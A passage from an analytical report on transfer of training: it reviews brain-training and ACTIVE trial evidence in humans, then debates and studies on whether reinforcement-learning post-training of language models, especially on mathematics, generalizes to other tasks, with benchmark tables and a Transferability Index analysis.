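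About two thirds of near transfer, meaning improvement on other memory tasks, remained after both corrections. Far transfer, to reasoning, language or speed, was small to begin with, and either correction alone removed most of it. An earlier meta-analysis that Redick and colleagues cite found the same pattern. Working-memory training improved nonverbal ability by 0.38 compared with untreated groups and by 0.00 compared with treated ones.

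The correction involved some questionable choices. When a set of studies gave no clear sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally picked the estimate closest to zero, which favours their conclusion, although it also kept the estimates for some programmes from being negative. But the result does not depend on this rule. When they pooled all 70 samples that compared working-memory training with an active control, without any correction, far transfer was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.07).

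Sala and colleagues checked whether the average of zero hid some programmes that work and others that do harm. They found almost no differences beyond what chance would produce, in any age group or type of training. Their evidence is thinner for some programmes than others. For example, only three of the chess samples had an active control, and the ten sets did not include commercial brain-training packages. They call the lack of far transfer an "invariant of human cognition", which is a stronger claim than short programmes can support. But their conclusion seems sound for working-memory training of the usual length.

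### Longer training, and people who improve more

Defenders of brain training object that most of these programmes were too short. Schmiedek and colleagues (2010) had younger and older adults practise a range of memory and speed tasks for about a hundred daily sessions. The participants improved on some reasoning tests they had not practised, and the researchers used several tests for each ability, so the result doesn't depend on one test's quirks. This is better evidence for far transfer than the 2008 experiment. But the gains were modest for so much practice, and the comparison groups had no training, so greater effort, confidence and familiarity with testing over a hundred days could easily have contributed to the gains.

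Another defence is that far transfer happens only in people who first achieve near transfer. Pahor and colleagues (2022) found that people who did better on untrained versions of the n-back task after training also did better on matrix problems. But in two of their three trials, the training groups as a whole gained no more on the matrix problems than the control groups. Redick and colleagues describe a similar study by Jaeggi's group, in which the children who improved most at the n-back were the ones whose intelligence scores rose.

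These findings may mean that training works for some people, but they could also arise if it works for nobody. Suppose half the people in a training group are keen and the other half are bored. The keen half will improve more at the n-back and also try harder on the final reasoning test, so the two gains will be correlated even if the n-back did nothing for reasoning. Random assignment makes the training group comparable with the control group, but the people who improved may still differ from those who did not. To test whether training works for some people, researchers would have to identify the likely improvers before training starts and then assign them at random to the training or control group.

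### The ACTIVE trial

The best-known evidence of practical benefits comes from ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), an American trial that recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a control group that had no contact with the trainers. Training consisted of ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. The memory and reasoning groups learned strategies, such as how to remember a list of words. The speed group worked at a computer, picking out objects shown for shorter and shorter times. The researchers then randomly chose about half of those who had completed at least eight sessions to receive up to eight booster sessions over the next three years.

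Each kind of training improved the ability it targeted, and the gains in speed and reasoning were still measurable ten years later. Wider benefits were much less clear. *Cognitive rehabilitation of neuropsychological deficits and mild cognitive impairment* reports no effect on everyday functioning after two years. After ten years, trained participants reported less difficulty with daily tasks than the control group, but they knew they had been trained. People with speed or reasoning training caused fewer car crashes over six years, but *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* points out that they also had more crashes that were not their fault, so their total was no lower. Even *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (Gross, Rebok and Boot, 2019), an introduction to new research on the trial, concedes that cognitive training usually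 fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday life.

Dementia is the outcome that has attracted the most attention. A ten-year follow-up put the risk 29% lower after speed training, a result that only just reached statistical significance, according to *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, then searched the records of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, for 2,021 of the participants. Within 20 years, 48.7% of the control group had received a diagnosis of dementia, against 43.6% of the speed group. Hazard ratios compare the rates at which two groups receive a diagnosis, so a ratio of 0.75 means a rate one quarter lower:

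| Comparison | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Memory training against control | 0.85 | 0.70 to 1.02 |
| Reasoning training against control | 0.88 | 0.73 to 1.07 |
| Speed training against control | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.05 |
| Speed training with boosters against control | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Speed training without boosters against control | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.27 |
| Speed training with boosters against speed training without | 0.81 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

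The three comparisons between whole groups gave very similar results, and none was significant. The encouraging figure is the 0.75 for speed training with boosters. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the medical statistician Baptiste Leurent called this comparison unfair because only people who had completed most of their sessions could receive boosters, while the control group included everyone. Of the trained people who completed too few sessions, 52% later received a diagnosis, against 43% of those who completed enough, so leaving them out favours the training. Leurent added that the researchers had compared six such subgroups with the control group and had not adjusted for the chance of a lucky result.

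Selection does not explain everything, because the people who had speed training without boosters had also completed most of their sessions, and they did no better than the control group. Comparing speed trainees with and without boosters is more informative, because boosters were assigned at random. This comparison suggests a 19% reduction, but the confidence interval just reaches no effect. Boosters made no significant difference in the memory and reasoning groups.

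There are other reasons for caution. The preregistration, in which researchers state their analysis in advance, did not mention the boosters. Coe and colleagues call this an oversight and note that the boosters had been part of the trial's design from the start. One coauthor owns stock in Posit Science, which sells the speed training. The control group also had no contact with the trainers, so any benefit could come partly from regular meetings with other people.

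The result justifies another trial. Delaying dementia with some 20 hours of practice would be valuable, but even that would not show far transfer in the sense of better reasoning or memory. The diagnoses come from insurance records, which don't measure how well people thought before they became ill.

### Greater capacity or better use of it

People who practice a task become much better at it and somewhat better at similar tasks. Von Bastian and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Training may increase a person's capacity, meaning the total mental resources available, or it may help the person use the same resources more efficiently. They compare this to weightlifting, where someone who can now lift a heavier object may have grown more muscle or learned to use leverage.

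The two explanations predict different patterns of transfer. A person with more working memory should do better at anything that needs it, including mental arithmetic, matrix puzzles and following a complicated sentence, while a person who has found a good method for the n-back should do better only where that method applies. Some participants in Redick and colleagues' experiment described methods such as grouping the letters in threes or picturing each letter inside the square, and the one who reached an *n* of 10 did both. Neither method helps with matrix puzzles. The college student who practised recalling strings of digits had also improved in efficiency, not capacity.

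Von Bastian and colleagues find little evidence that training increases working memory capacity and a good deal of evidence that it improves efficiency. Sala and colleagues interpret their results similarly. We would expect near transfer without far transfer if people had learned to handle a family of memory tasks while their working memory capacity stayed the same.

Greater efficiency may improve performance on many tasks, because a basic mental operation that becomes automatic leaves more attention for everything else a person is doing. Broad gains alone therefore don't show that capacity has increased. A better test would include tasks that need the same ability but rule out the methods people are likely to use, such as a memory task with shapes that are hard to name or group.

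The original argument for the n-back also relied too much on correlation. Von Bastian and colleagues note that two abilities may be correlated because a shared biological basis helped both develop, even if neither uses the other. Tall people tend to have long arms and long legs, but we wouldn't expect stretching the arms to lengthen the legs.

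## Three views of what benchmark training does to a model

AI researchers and company heads hold three main views about what targeted training does. Some think a model gets better only at what it practises, so developers have to train each skill separately. Others think practice on enough different tasks produces general ability, as pretraining did. A third group thinks post-training adds little and mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Most of their arguments come from interviews, blog posts and company essays, not experiments, and several of them run companies that would profit if they were right.

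### Each skill has to be trained

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described a puzzle to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview from November 2025. Models did very well on hard tests but had much less economic effect than their scores suggested. A coding model might fix one bug by introducing another and then, when the user complained, bring back the first. (Coding agents have improved a great deal since, but developers have also trained them heavily on coding.)

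Sutskever's main explanation is how developers choose training tasks. In pretraining they used all the text they could get, so they had few choices to make. For RL they have to decide which environments to build, and Sutskever suspects they take ideas from the benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally, because they want good scores when they release a model. If models also generalize poorly, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness. His second, "more whimsical" explanation is that RL makes models too single-minded, which would be a kind of negative transfer.

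He then compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

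The comparison shows why a high score means less after heavy practice, but it doesn't show that the 10,000 hours did nothing for the student's other abilities. The student who needed only 100 hours was probably more able to begin with, as Sutskever implies when he says that such people have "it". Schools that sent their most able pupils to Latin made it similarly hard to separate the effect of the training from the ability pupils already had.

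Sutskever also told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows far less, yet avoids mistakes that models make. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, he said, but hardly for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He concludes that people learn better.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, attributes uneven gains in ability to the nature of benchmarks. He notes that almost any benchmark can serve as an RL environment, so laboratories can build others close to it in what he calls the embedding space, where texts that a model treats as similar lie near each other. The model then improves sharply on tasks close to those environments and much less on others. Karpathy calls training on the test set "a new art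 form", though the practice he describes is training on material similar to the test questions rather than on the questions themselves.

He also thinks that RL has taught models to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back when an approach fails. These habits could help with many tasks, so his account allows for some far transfer.

The researcher Gavin Leech reached a similar judgement in a review of the year's progress. Leech (2025), in *AI in 2025*, found that models had improved at things developers had worked on, such as coding and vision, and not hugely at everything else. In his view, this is what we would expect if training were bringing more tasks into the training distribution, the range of material a model has learned from, without making the model much better outside it. With low confidence, he divided the apparent progress of 2025 into five equal parts:

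- real improvement in general ability
- hidden leaks of test questions into the training data
- training toward benchmarks
- training toward a narrow set of useful tasks
- cheating by people

By this estimate, general improvement accounted for one fifth of the apparent progress. A programmer objected in a comment on the post that Leech had badly understated the change in coding, where people had gone in a year from typing code to mostly writing prompts. Leech agreed that coding was an exception. This exception fits his view, since coding is among the skills that laboratories train most.

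Another comment is harder for him to answer. People use a tool only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so a model could get steadily better at bookkeeping for years before any bookkeeper found it useful. Slow growth in usefulness outside coding could therefore hide real progress.

Tom Reed takes the argument furthest. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, asks whether AI systems that take over AI research could quickly become superhuman at everything without leaving the data centre. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) He thinks they could not, for these reasons:

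1. Models get good at what they practise. They could outscore law graduates on the bar exam, for example, while remaining far from able to practise law.
2. For most tasks, companies don't have the material for practice. The internet is full of advice about running a business or winning an election, but it has few records of the steps people took. Programming is different because the code is the work itself. Reed compares learning other jobs from text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
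3. A model that learns more from each example doesn't solve this problem, because for many tasks there are no examples.
4. Simulations don't solve it either. Researchers who have never seen a task done well can't tell whether success in the simulation would carry over to the real thing. Success in a market also depends on what customers want, which they reveal only by their choices.

Reed concludes that models will become good at most work only after companies use them for it and collect the results, and that until then they will keep improving on benchmarks that no longer measure much.

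The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is disputed. If practice at programming also makes a model better at planning or noticing mistakes, the model may not need records of every other job. As evidence, Reed points to how uneven models' abilities are and how hard developers work for each new one. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that makes environments, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes a single failure in a leading model. He also quotes Zhengdong Wang, who observes that each increase in scale used to bring "bundles of capabilities", but developers now have to work for every one.

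Reed admits that RL may transfer better than this suggests, but he would have expected companies to show it by now. One reader replied that progress may not be smooth. In an effect called grokking, a network that has only memorized its training examples suddenly begins to solve new ones after much more training. That could happen with RL too, but the reader acknowledged that nobody knows where the threshold would be.

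Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, infers from laboratories' purchases that they expect models to go on generalizing poorly. Laboratories pay suppliers for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job, as people do. He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, in advance, but notes that much work depends on skills that matter only in one workplace.

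Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that people are valuable because an employer doesn't have to arrange special training for every small part of their job.

Ng holds a less pessimistic version of this view. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he describes the same laborious work, in which developers build many simulated environments so that a model can practise a narrow set of tasks. But he thinks that models also generalize to a limited degree, and that this and the piecemeal work will together keep progress rapid. *A Bear Case*, a set of forecasts from early 2025, gives a bleaker version that is easier to test. It predicts that RL will make models reliable at fixed tasks, that they will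 fail outside those tasks, and that RL will not generalize meaningfully to areas where answers are hard to check.

### Breadth brings generality

The best argument on the other side is that pretraining also optimizes a single measured target. For a text of T words, w₁ to w_T, the score is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and the sum runs over all the words. Lower is better. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Training does nothing but reduce the average of these numbers.

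A narrow rule of this kind can still require many abilities, because the texts differ so much. Knowing chemistry makes the next word of a chemistry textbook easier to predict, and knowing arithmetic helps with the total at the bottom of a bill. A model trained to predict all of these texts benefits from learning about each subject, and benefits even more from learning anything that helps with several. Developers trained models only to reduce their prediction error, and got models that could translate, summarize and write simple programs. Even Sutskever agrees that more pretraining made models better at nearly everything, more or less uniformly.

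Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects RL to generalize broadly once it covers a wide range of tasks, as pretraining did once it covered a wide range of text. He made the comparison in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words of literary text, much of it fan fiction as Amodei remembers it, and models that got better at predicting this text did not get much better at predicting other kinds. Broad generalization appeared only with GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that list.

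Amodei believes RL is now going through the same change. Laboratories began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are adding many other tasks. Patel asked him why they build environments for particular programs if models will soon be able to learn on the fly. Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei said that "the goal is not to teach the model every possible skill". In his view, an environment is meant to add variety, like a document in pretraining, which nobody chose just so that the model would know it.

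If he is right, Patel's inference from the laboratories' spending fails, because a laboratory seeking broad ability might buy the same environments as one patching individual weaknesses. We could tell the two apart only by testing their models on skills nobody had built an environment for.

The comparison with GPT-2 has weaknesses. GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of GPT-1 and was trained on much more text, so breadth was not the only change. It's also unclear how much of the apparent generalization from pretraining is simply coverage. In the earlier interview, Patel suggested to Sutskever that a pretrained model might resemble the student with 10,000 hours of practice after all, because the corpus already contains that practice. Sutskever replied that it was very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data. If coverage is most of the explanation, RL on a thousand kinds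 of task would produce a model that is good at those tasks but perhaps not at other kinds.

Patel also objects that RL has no public trend comparable to the one in pretraining, where the loss fell predictably as computing power grew over many orders of magnitude. Patel accuses optimists of using the prestige of the pretraining trend to justify forecasts about RL. Amodei answers that scores on mathematics contests rise by about the same amount each time the length of RL training doubles, and that Anthropic sees this pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks. But the models practised these kinds of task, so the scores don't show how much the training helps with others.

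Amodei made a more direct claim about far transfer when he told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", meaning from tasks that can be checked automatically to tasks that can't. He gave no figures, and he expressed a little doubt about this generalization. If AI falls short of his expectations over the next ten years, he thinks the most likely technical reason is that models will master all the tasks that can be checked but only some of those that can't, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Reed complains that each of Amodei's answers in the interview returns to a weak analogy with GPT-2.

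Mechanize, the company whose week-long environments Reed describes, has a more detailed plan. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) concede that RL as laboratories then practised it generalized poorly, leaving models unreliable outside the situations they had trained on. They compare this with the years before GPT-3, when developers had to adapt a pretrained model separately to each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. They expect RL to make a similar advance when laboratories train on thousands of varied environments instead of a few.

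Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them. GPT-3's training text would take tens of thousands of years to write. DeepSeek-R1's RL used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and it would need about a thousand times as many to match the pretraining compute of a leading model. If the number of tasks grows in proportion, that means about 6,000 years of human work. Barnett and colleagues put the order of magnitude at 10,000 years, about as much labour as it took to make Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

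Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so they propose "replication training". The model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program serves as the answer key. They hope that long tasks like this will teach a model to read instructions closely, work without errors, notice its earlier mistakes and keep going when it hits an obstacle. Many other jobs use these skills too, so they could plausibly be the shared elements that Thorndike's theory requires.

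An obvious gap in the proposal is that all ten thousand years of practice copying software would be programming. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that exact copying is rare in ordinary software work, that good tests are hard to write, and that the resulting models might still be poor at management or at planning outside software. Mechanize also sells RL environments, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to build them, so they would profit if laboratories accepted their conclusion that training needs far more environments. That financial interest is no reason to dismiss their arithmetic.

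### Training selects among existing abilities

The third view is that post-training mostly selects among abilities the model acquired in pretraining. RL would turn a method that the base model uses only occasionally into its usual one, so Pass@1 would rise a lot while Pass@N, for a large N, would hardly change. In terms of the brain-training debate, the model would gain efficiency but not capacity. Leech calls this a deflationary theory of RL. Selection could still improve performance on distant tasks if the selected habit, such as checking one's work, is useful there and the base model already had the other abilities those tasks require.

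### How much spills over to tasks without a check

Leech wrote in a post that after two years it was still unclear whether RL on tasks with automatic checks improved performance on tasks without them. Pfau strongly disagreed in a comment. He suggested asking Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, to describe a paper, propose follow-up experiments or explain a scientific topic, and said that a model with only pretraining surely could not do as well.

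That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because Claude had also had other kinds of post-training. Pfau recognized this and conceded that SFT on enough carefully chosen scientific material might produce an equally good model, but he thought it would take far too much human labour.

Leech then proposed a measure, the relative improvement on tasks without checks divided by the relative improvement on tasks with them. He guessed that the ratio was below 10%. By that guess, RL that improved a model by 40% on mathematics and coding problems would improve it by less than 4% on work that no program can grade.

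Pfau answered with a different measure, the number of indirect exercises that help as much as one direct exercise. In his example, a model trains on olympiad problems and then has to judge which of two proofs is clearer. He guessed that the number was usually between three and ten, so 1,000 exercises in comparing proofs would help as much as 3,000 to 10,000 olympiad problems.

The gap between the two guesses depends on how quickly the returns from training diminish. If each exercise adds the same amount, and direct training works equally well on both kinds of task, Pfau's guess means a spillover of 10 to 33%, not far above Leech's. But suppose that the first 100 exercises add nothing measurable and every tenfold increase after that adds 10 points, roughly the pattern Amodei describes for mathematics contests. Then 100,000 direct exercises add 30 points, while 100,000 olympiad problems, worth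 10,000 to 33,000 direct exercises, add 20 to 25 points. The spillover is then between two thirds and five sixths, many times Leech's estimate.

Pfau and Leech were also considering tasks at different distances from the training. Pfau had in mind nearby tasks, such as judging the clarity of a proof, which is still mathematics. Leech was asking about unchecked tasks in general. Both could be right if transfer is strong for nearby tasks but weakens quickly with distance. Neither had measurements, and Leech pointed out that outsiders don't know which environments the laboratories use, so they can't tell which tasks are untrained.

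One example changed Leech's mind a little. A reader noted that Claude had been getting better at Pokémon video games, apparently without training on them. Leech suspected that developers train on any benchmark people talk about, but said an explicit denial would persuade him. Another reader found such a denial on the page that broadcasts the games, and Leech accepted it. This is a real case of improvement on an untrained task, although Claude may have had fairly similar training, such as practice at reading screens or carrying out long tasks.

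One reader in the discussion thought that RL teaches a model some working habits that transfer, such as writing notes that don't confuse it later and following a sensible order of work (reading the documentation, writing the code, then running the tests). The reader expected the largest gains, though, to be things that don't transfer at all, such as knowing where to put a function in a program. Leech agreed that the working habits transfer and added backtracking, the habit of abandoning an approach that isn't working, but he complained that people had hoped for much more. The two sides still disagree about how much of general competence consists of such habits.

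### What each view predicts

If a model trained only on mathematics did not improve in other subjects, that would not settle the matter. People who think each skill needs its own training expect this result, but so do Barnett and colleagues, who say that narrow RL generalizes poorly. A better test would keep the amount of training the same, vary the number of kinds of task, and measure performance on a kind left out of training. To test whether RL selects existing abilities, researchers have to compare the trained model with many attempts by the base model. More than one view could be partly right, since RL might select abilities on some tasks and create them on others.

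In their simplest forms, the three views lead to these predictions:

| Question | Each skill has to be trained | Breadth brings generality | Training selects existing abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far do gains from one kind of task reach? | To similar tasks, and little further | Not far while the training is narrow | To any task where the same habits help and the base model already has the other abilities needed |
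| Does the model gain new abilities? | Yes, but mainly the ones it practised | Yes, including some that no environment taught | Few or none; Pass@1 rises much more than Pass@N at large N |
| What does more varied training add? | Roughly one skill for each kind of task added | Growing gains on kinds of task left out of training, perhaps after a threshold | More of the base model's abilities become reliable, up to a limit set by pretraining |
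| What happens to unscored work? | Little improvement until developers collect feedback from the work itself | Substantial improvement, though perhaps less than on tasks with a check | Improvement where the base model could already do the work occasionally |

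## How far gains from mathematics training reach

Researchers have studied transfer in language models most thoroughly with mathematics. In the usual experiment, which resembles the chess trials, they train a model on mathematics alone and then compare it with the base model on other subjects. The results depend a good deal on the training method, and also on how the tests are graded.

### The same problems, taught in different ways

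Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a medium-sized open model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RL, in which it made 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. They trained the other two with SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One of these copies learned from solutions with long reasoning before the answer, and the other from more direct solutions. All three copies went through the problems about one and a half times.

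The table shows their scores in per cent, from the July 2025 version of the paper:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Contest mathematics, mostly easier | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
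| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Exams for health workers | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
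| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Recognizing invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all twelve benchmarks. It gained 11 points in programming, although its RL training covered only mathematics. The SFT model with long reasoning did nearly as well on most of the mathematics benchmarks and on science, but it got worse at programming and at all four tasks that Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning tasks.

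One example shows how a model can get worse. The models had to repeat a request for a resignation email word for word and then write the email. The RL model did both. The SFT model produced more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of circular reasoning about what the user wanted and never wrote the email.

### The Transferability Index

To express transfer as a single number, Huan and colleagues introduced the Transferability Index. They first calculate the relative gain on each benchmark:

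relative gain = (trained model's score − base model's score) / base model's score

They then average the gains within each group of four benchmarks and divide by the average for mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on the untrained group) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

An index of 100 means the other tasks improved by the same proportion as mathematics, and a negative index means they got worse.

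The RL model's relative gains on the four mathematics benchmarks were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. On the non-reasoning tasks they were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 52%. The index is therefore 100 × 52/176, or about 29. Most of it comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%, so a rise of 18 points counts as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index is about 5.

A single benchmark also accounts for most of the index for the other reasoning tasks. The gains were 35% in science, 37% in programming, 511% in planning and 7% on the health exams. These scores give an index of 84 (the paper prints 79.6), but only 15 without the planning benchmark, ACPBench. The next table repeats the calculation for all three models. The figures without the outliers are not in the paper and were calculated for this report from the published scores.

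| Model | Other reasoning | Other reasoning without ACPBench | Non-reasoning | Non-reasoning without CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 84 | 15 | 29 | 5 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 86 | −1 | −41 | −37 |
| SFT, direct solutions | 742 | −25 | −250 | −247 |

With ACPBench included, SFT with long reasoning appears to transfer slightly better than RL. The direct-solution model has by far the highest index for other reasoning, mainly because the index divides by the average gain in mathematics, which was only 18% for that model. Without ACPBench, which is an outlier, RL comes out ahead, but its transfer to other reasoning is about a seventh of its gain in mathematics, compared with more than four fifths on the full index.

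### Ability or answer format

The gain on ACPBench probably has little to do with planning. The questions are multiple choice, and blind guessing would score 25% with four options or 20% with five. The base model scored only 10.7%, so it must often have given answers that the grading program couldn't read or didn't accept. All three trained models scored between 65% and 69%, including the one that had barely improved on the AIME. They had all practised working through a question and finishing with a definite answer, which may explain most of the gain.

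CoQA is harder to judge, because only the RL model improved on it. Huan and colleagues also tested the developer's finished version of Qwen3-14B with its written reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, it scored 2.6% on CoQA and 5.5% on HaluEval. With reasoning off, it scored 44.1% and 70.7%. The weights were the same both times, so the gap must come from how the model answered rather than from a difference in stored knowledge. The RL model's 18 extra points on CoQA could have the same cause.

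The SFT models' low scores seem to reflect bad answering habits more than lost knowledge. On a yes-or-no task such as HaluEval, a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would still get about half the questions right by guessing, but the SFT models got only 2 or 3%. On OlympiadBench, the model with long reasoning scored slightly below the base model, even though it quadrupled its score on the AIME, which requires much the same mathematics. The researchers ran these two benchmarks with different testing software, so a mismatch between the model's long answers and one of the programs is a more likely explanation than a loss of ability. These failures still affect users, but bad answering habits should be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

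The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are the study's best evidence of far transfer. They are harder to attribute to tidier answers alone. A program, for example, has to run and pass its tests. But both gains come from a single RL run on a base model that had a lot to learn about answering questions of any kind.

### The audit of existing models

Before this experiment, Huan and colleagues had tested more than 20 open models that other groups had trained to reason, and they give indices for 15 of them. All nine SFT models had negative indices for non-reasoning tasks, from −3 to −166, while five of the six RL models had positive ones. For other reasoning tasks, 14 of the 15 models had a positive index. The paper's summary, that most models good at mathematics fail to transfer their gains, therefore fits the non-reasoning results better than the results for other reasoning.

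The comparison between SFT and RL is unfair. The researchers compared seven of the nine SFT models with instruct models, which had already learned to follow instructions, but compared all six RL models with base models, which mostly had not. Instruct models start with higher instruction-following scores, so their scores can fall further. OpenThinker2-7B, for example, scored 47.7% on IFEval. That is a large drop from the 80.0% scored by the instruct model it was trained from, but about the same as the 47.4% scored by the base model behind both.

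RL did not always prevent losses outside mathematics. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with RL, rose from 10.7% to 57.0% on AIME 2024, but its IFEval score fell from 83.8% to 59.8%. Its non-reasoning index is only −7 because the index measures losses relative to the gain in mathematics, which was large.

### Which subjects gain from training elsewhere

If practice at mathematics helps with programming, it may be because mathematics teaches something special, or because almost any RL would help. An experiment by Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, bears on this. They assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They then trained two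 base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, with RL on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six.

The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they had practised them. The pattern was much the same in both models. Training in other domains also helped much more with easy tests (MATH500 and simple programming exercises) than with hard ones (AIME and LiveCodeBench).

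Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three domains are common in pretraining data, so the base model already has abilities there that any RL can bring out. They did not measure how much of each domain the corpus contained, and differences in difficulty could explain some of the pattern. But if training on several different domains improves a model's mathematics, a gain in programming after mathematics training is weak evidence that the mathematics was responsible. The model may have picked up a habit that many kinds of RL teach, such as working step by step until it reaches an answer. The researchers tried to rule out gains that came only from following instructions better by continuing each run until its scores levelled off. Once the runs have all learned the format, it no longer explains differences between them, but it could still explain some of their gain over the base model.

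Training on harder mathematics did not produce broader gains. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B model either on a mixture of easy and hard mathematics problems or mostly on hard ones. Training mostly on hard problems raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming exercises, from 82.3% to 73.1%. The score on LiveCodeBench hardly changed. A developer who chose training problems only by their effect on the AIME score would have picked the set that made the model worse at simple programming.

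The clearest failures were in logic. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32B model trained mainly on mathematics, solved 47.5% of AIME 2024 but scored 0.5% on Zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. A 32B model trained on all of GURU, including puzzles of this kind, scored 45.2%. Format may also have lowered Open-Reasoner-Zero's score. The puzzles give partial credit, so a properly filled-in grid should earn some points even if the reasoning is bad. A score near zero suggests that the model wasn't producing a usable grid. If so, the score may understate its ability to reason about the clues.

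Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Curriculum*, found signs that RL on mathematics can have benefits that appear only after further training. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in three stages: brief SFT on 10,000 worked mathematics solutions, then RL on mathematics, then RL on mathematics, science, tables, code, simulation and logic together. The second stage raised scores on mathematics, science and table questions, lowered them on code and simulation, and left logic scores near zero. After the final stage, though, the models did better on every logic test than models that had skipped the second stage. On Zebra puzzles, Qwen scored 44.1% with the second stage and 40.1% without it, and Llama scored 41.1% with it and 32.9% without it.

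Across all the benchmarks, the mathematics stage added 3.6 points for Qwen and 4.5 for Llama. It may have prepared the models to learn other subjects, a kind of transfer that a test right after the mathematics stage would miss. But the full programme also included an extra stage of RL, so some of the advantage could come from more training of any kind. A fair control would spend the extra training time on another domain.

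Pang and colleagues may have found a loss in code, where Huan and colleagues found an 11-point gain, because the two studies had different starting points. Pang and colleagues measured the change from a model that had already imitated worked solutions, while Huan and colleagues measured it from a base model. If the first bit of training teaches a model to reason its way to an answer, mathematics training would add that skill only when it comes first.

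In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu et al. (2026) audited open models and ran their own experiments, training models with RL on one domain at a time. In both, they found that gains were large on tasks similar to the training, inconsistent on other tasks, and sometimes absent when a task required a different pattern of reasoning.

### What happens to particular skills

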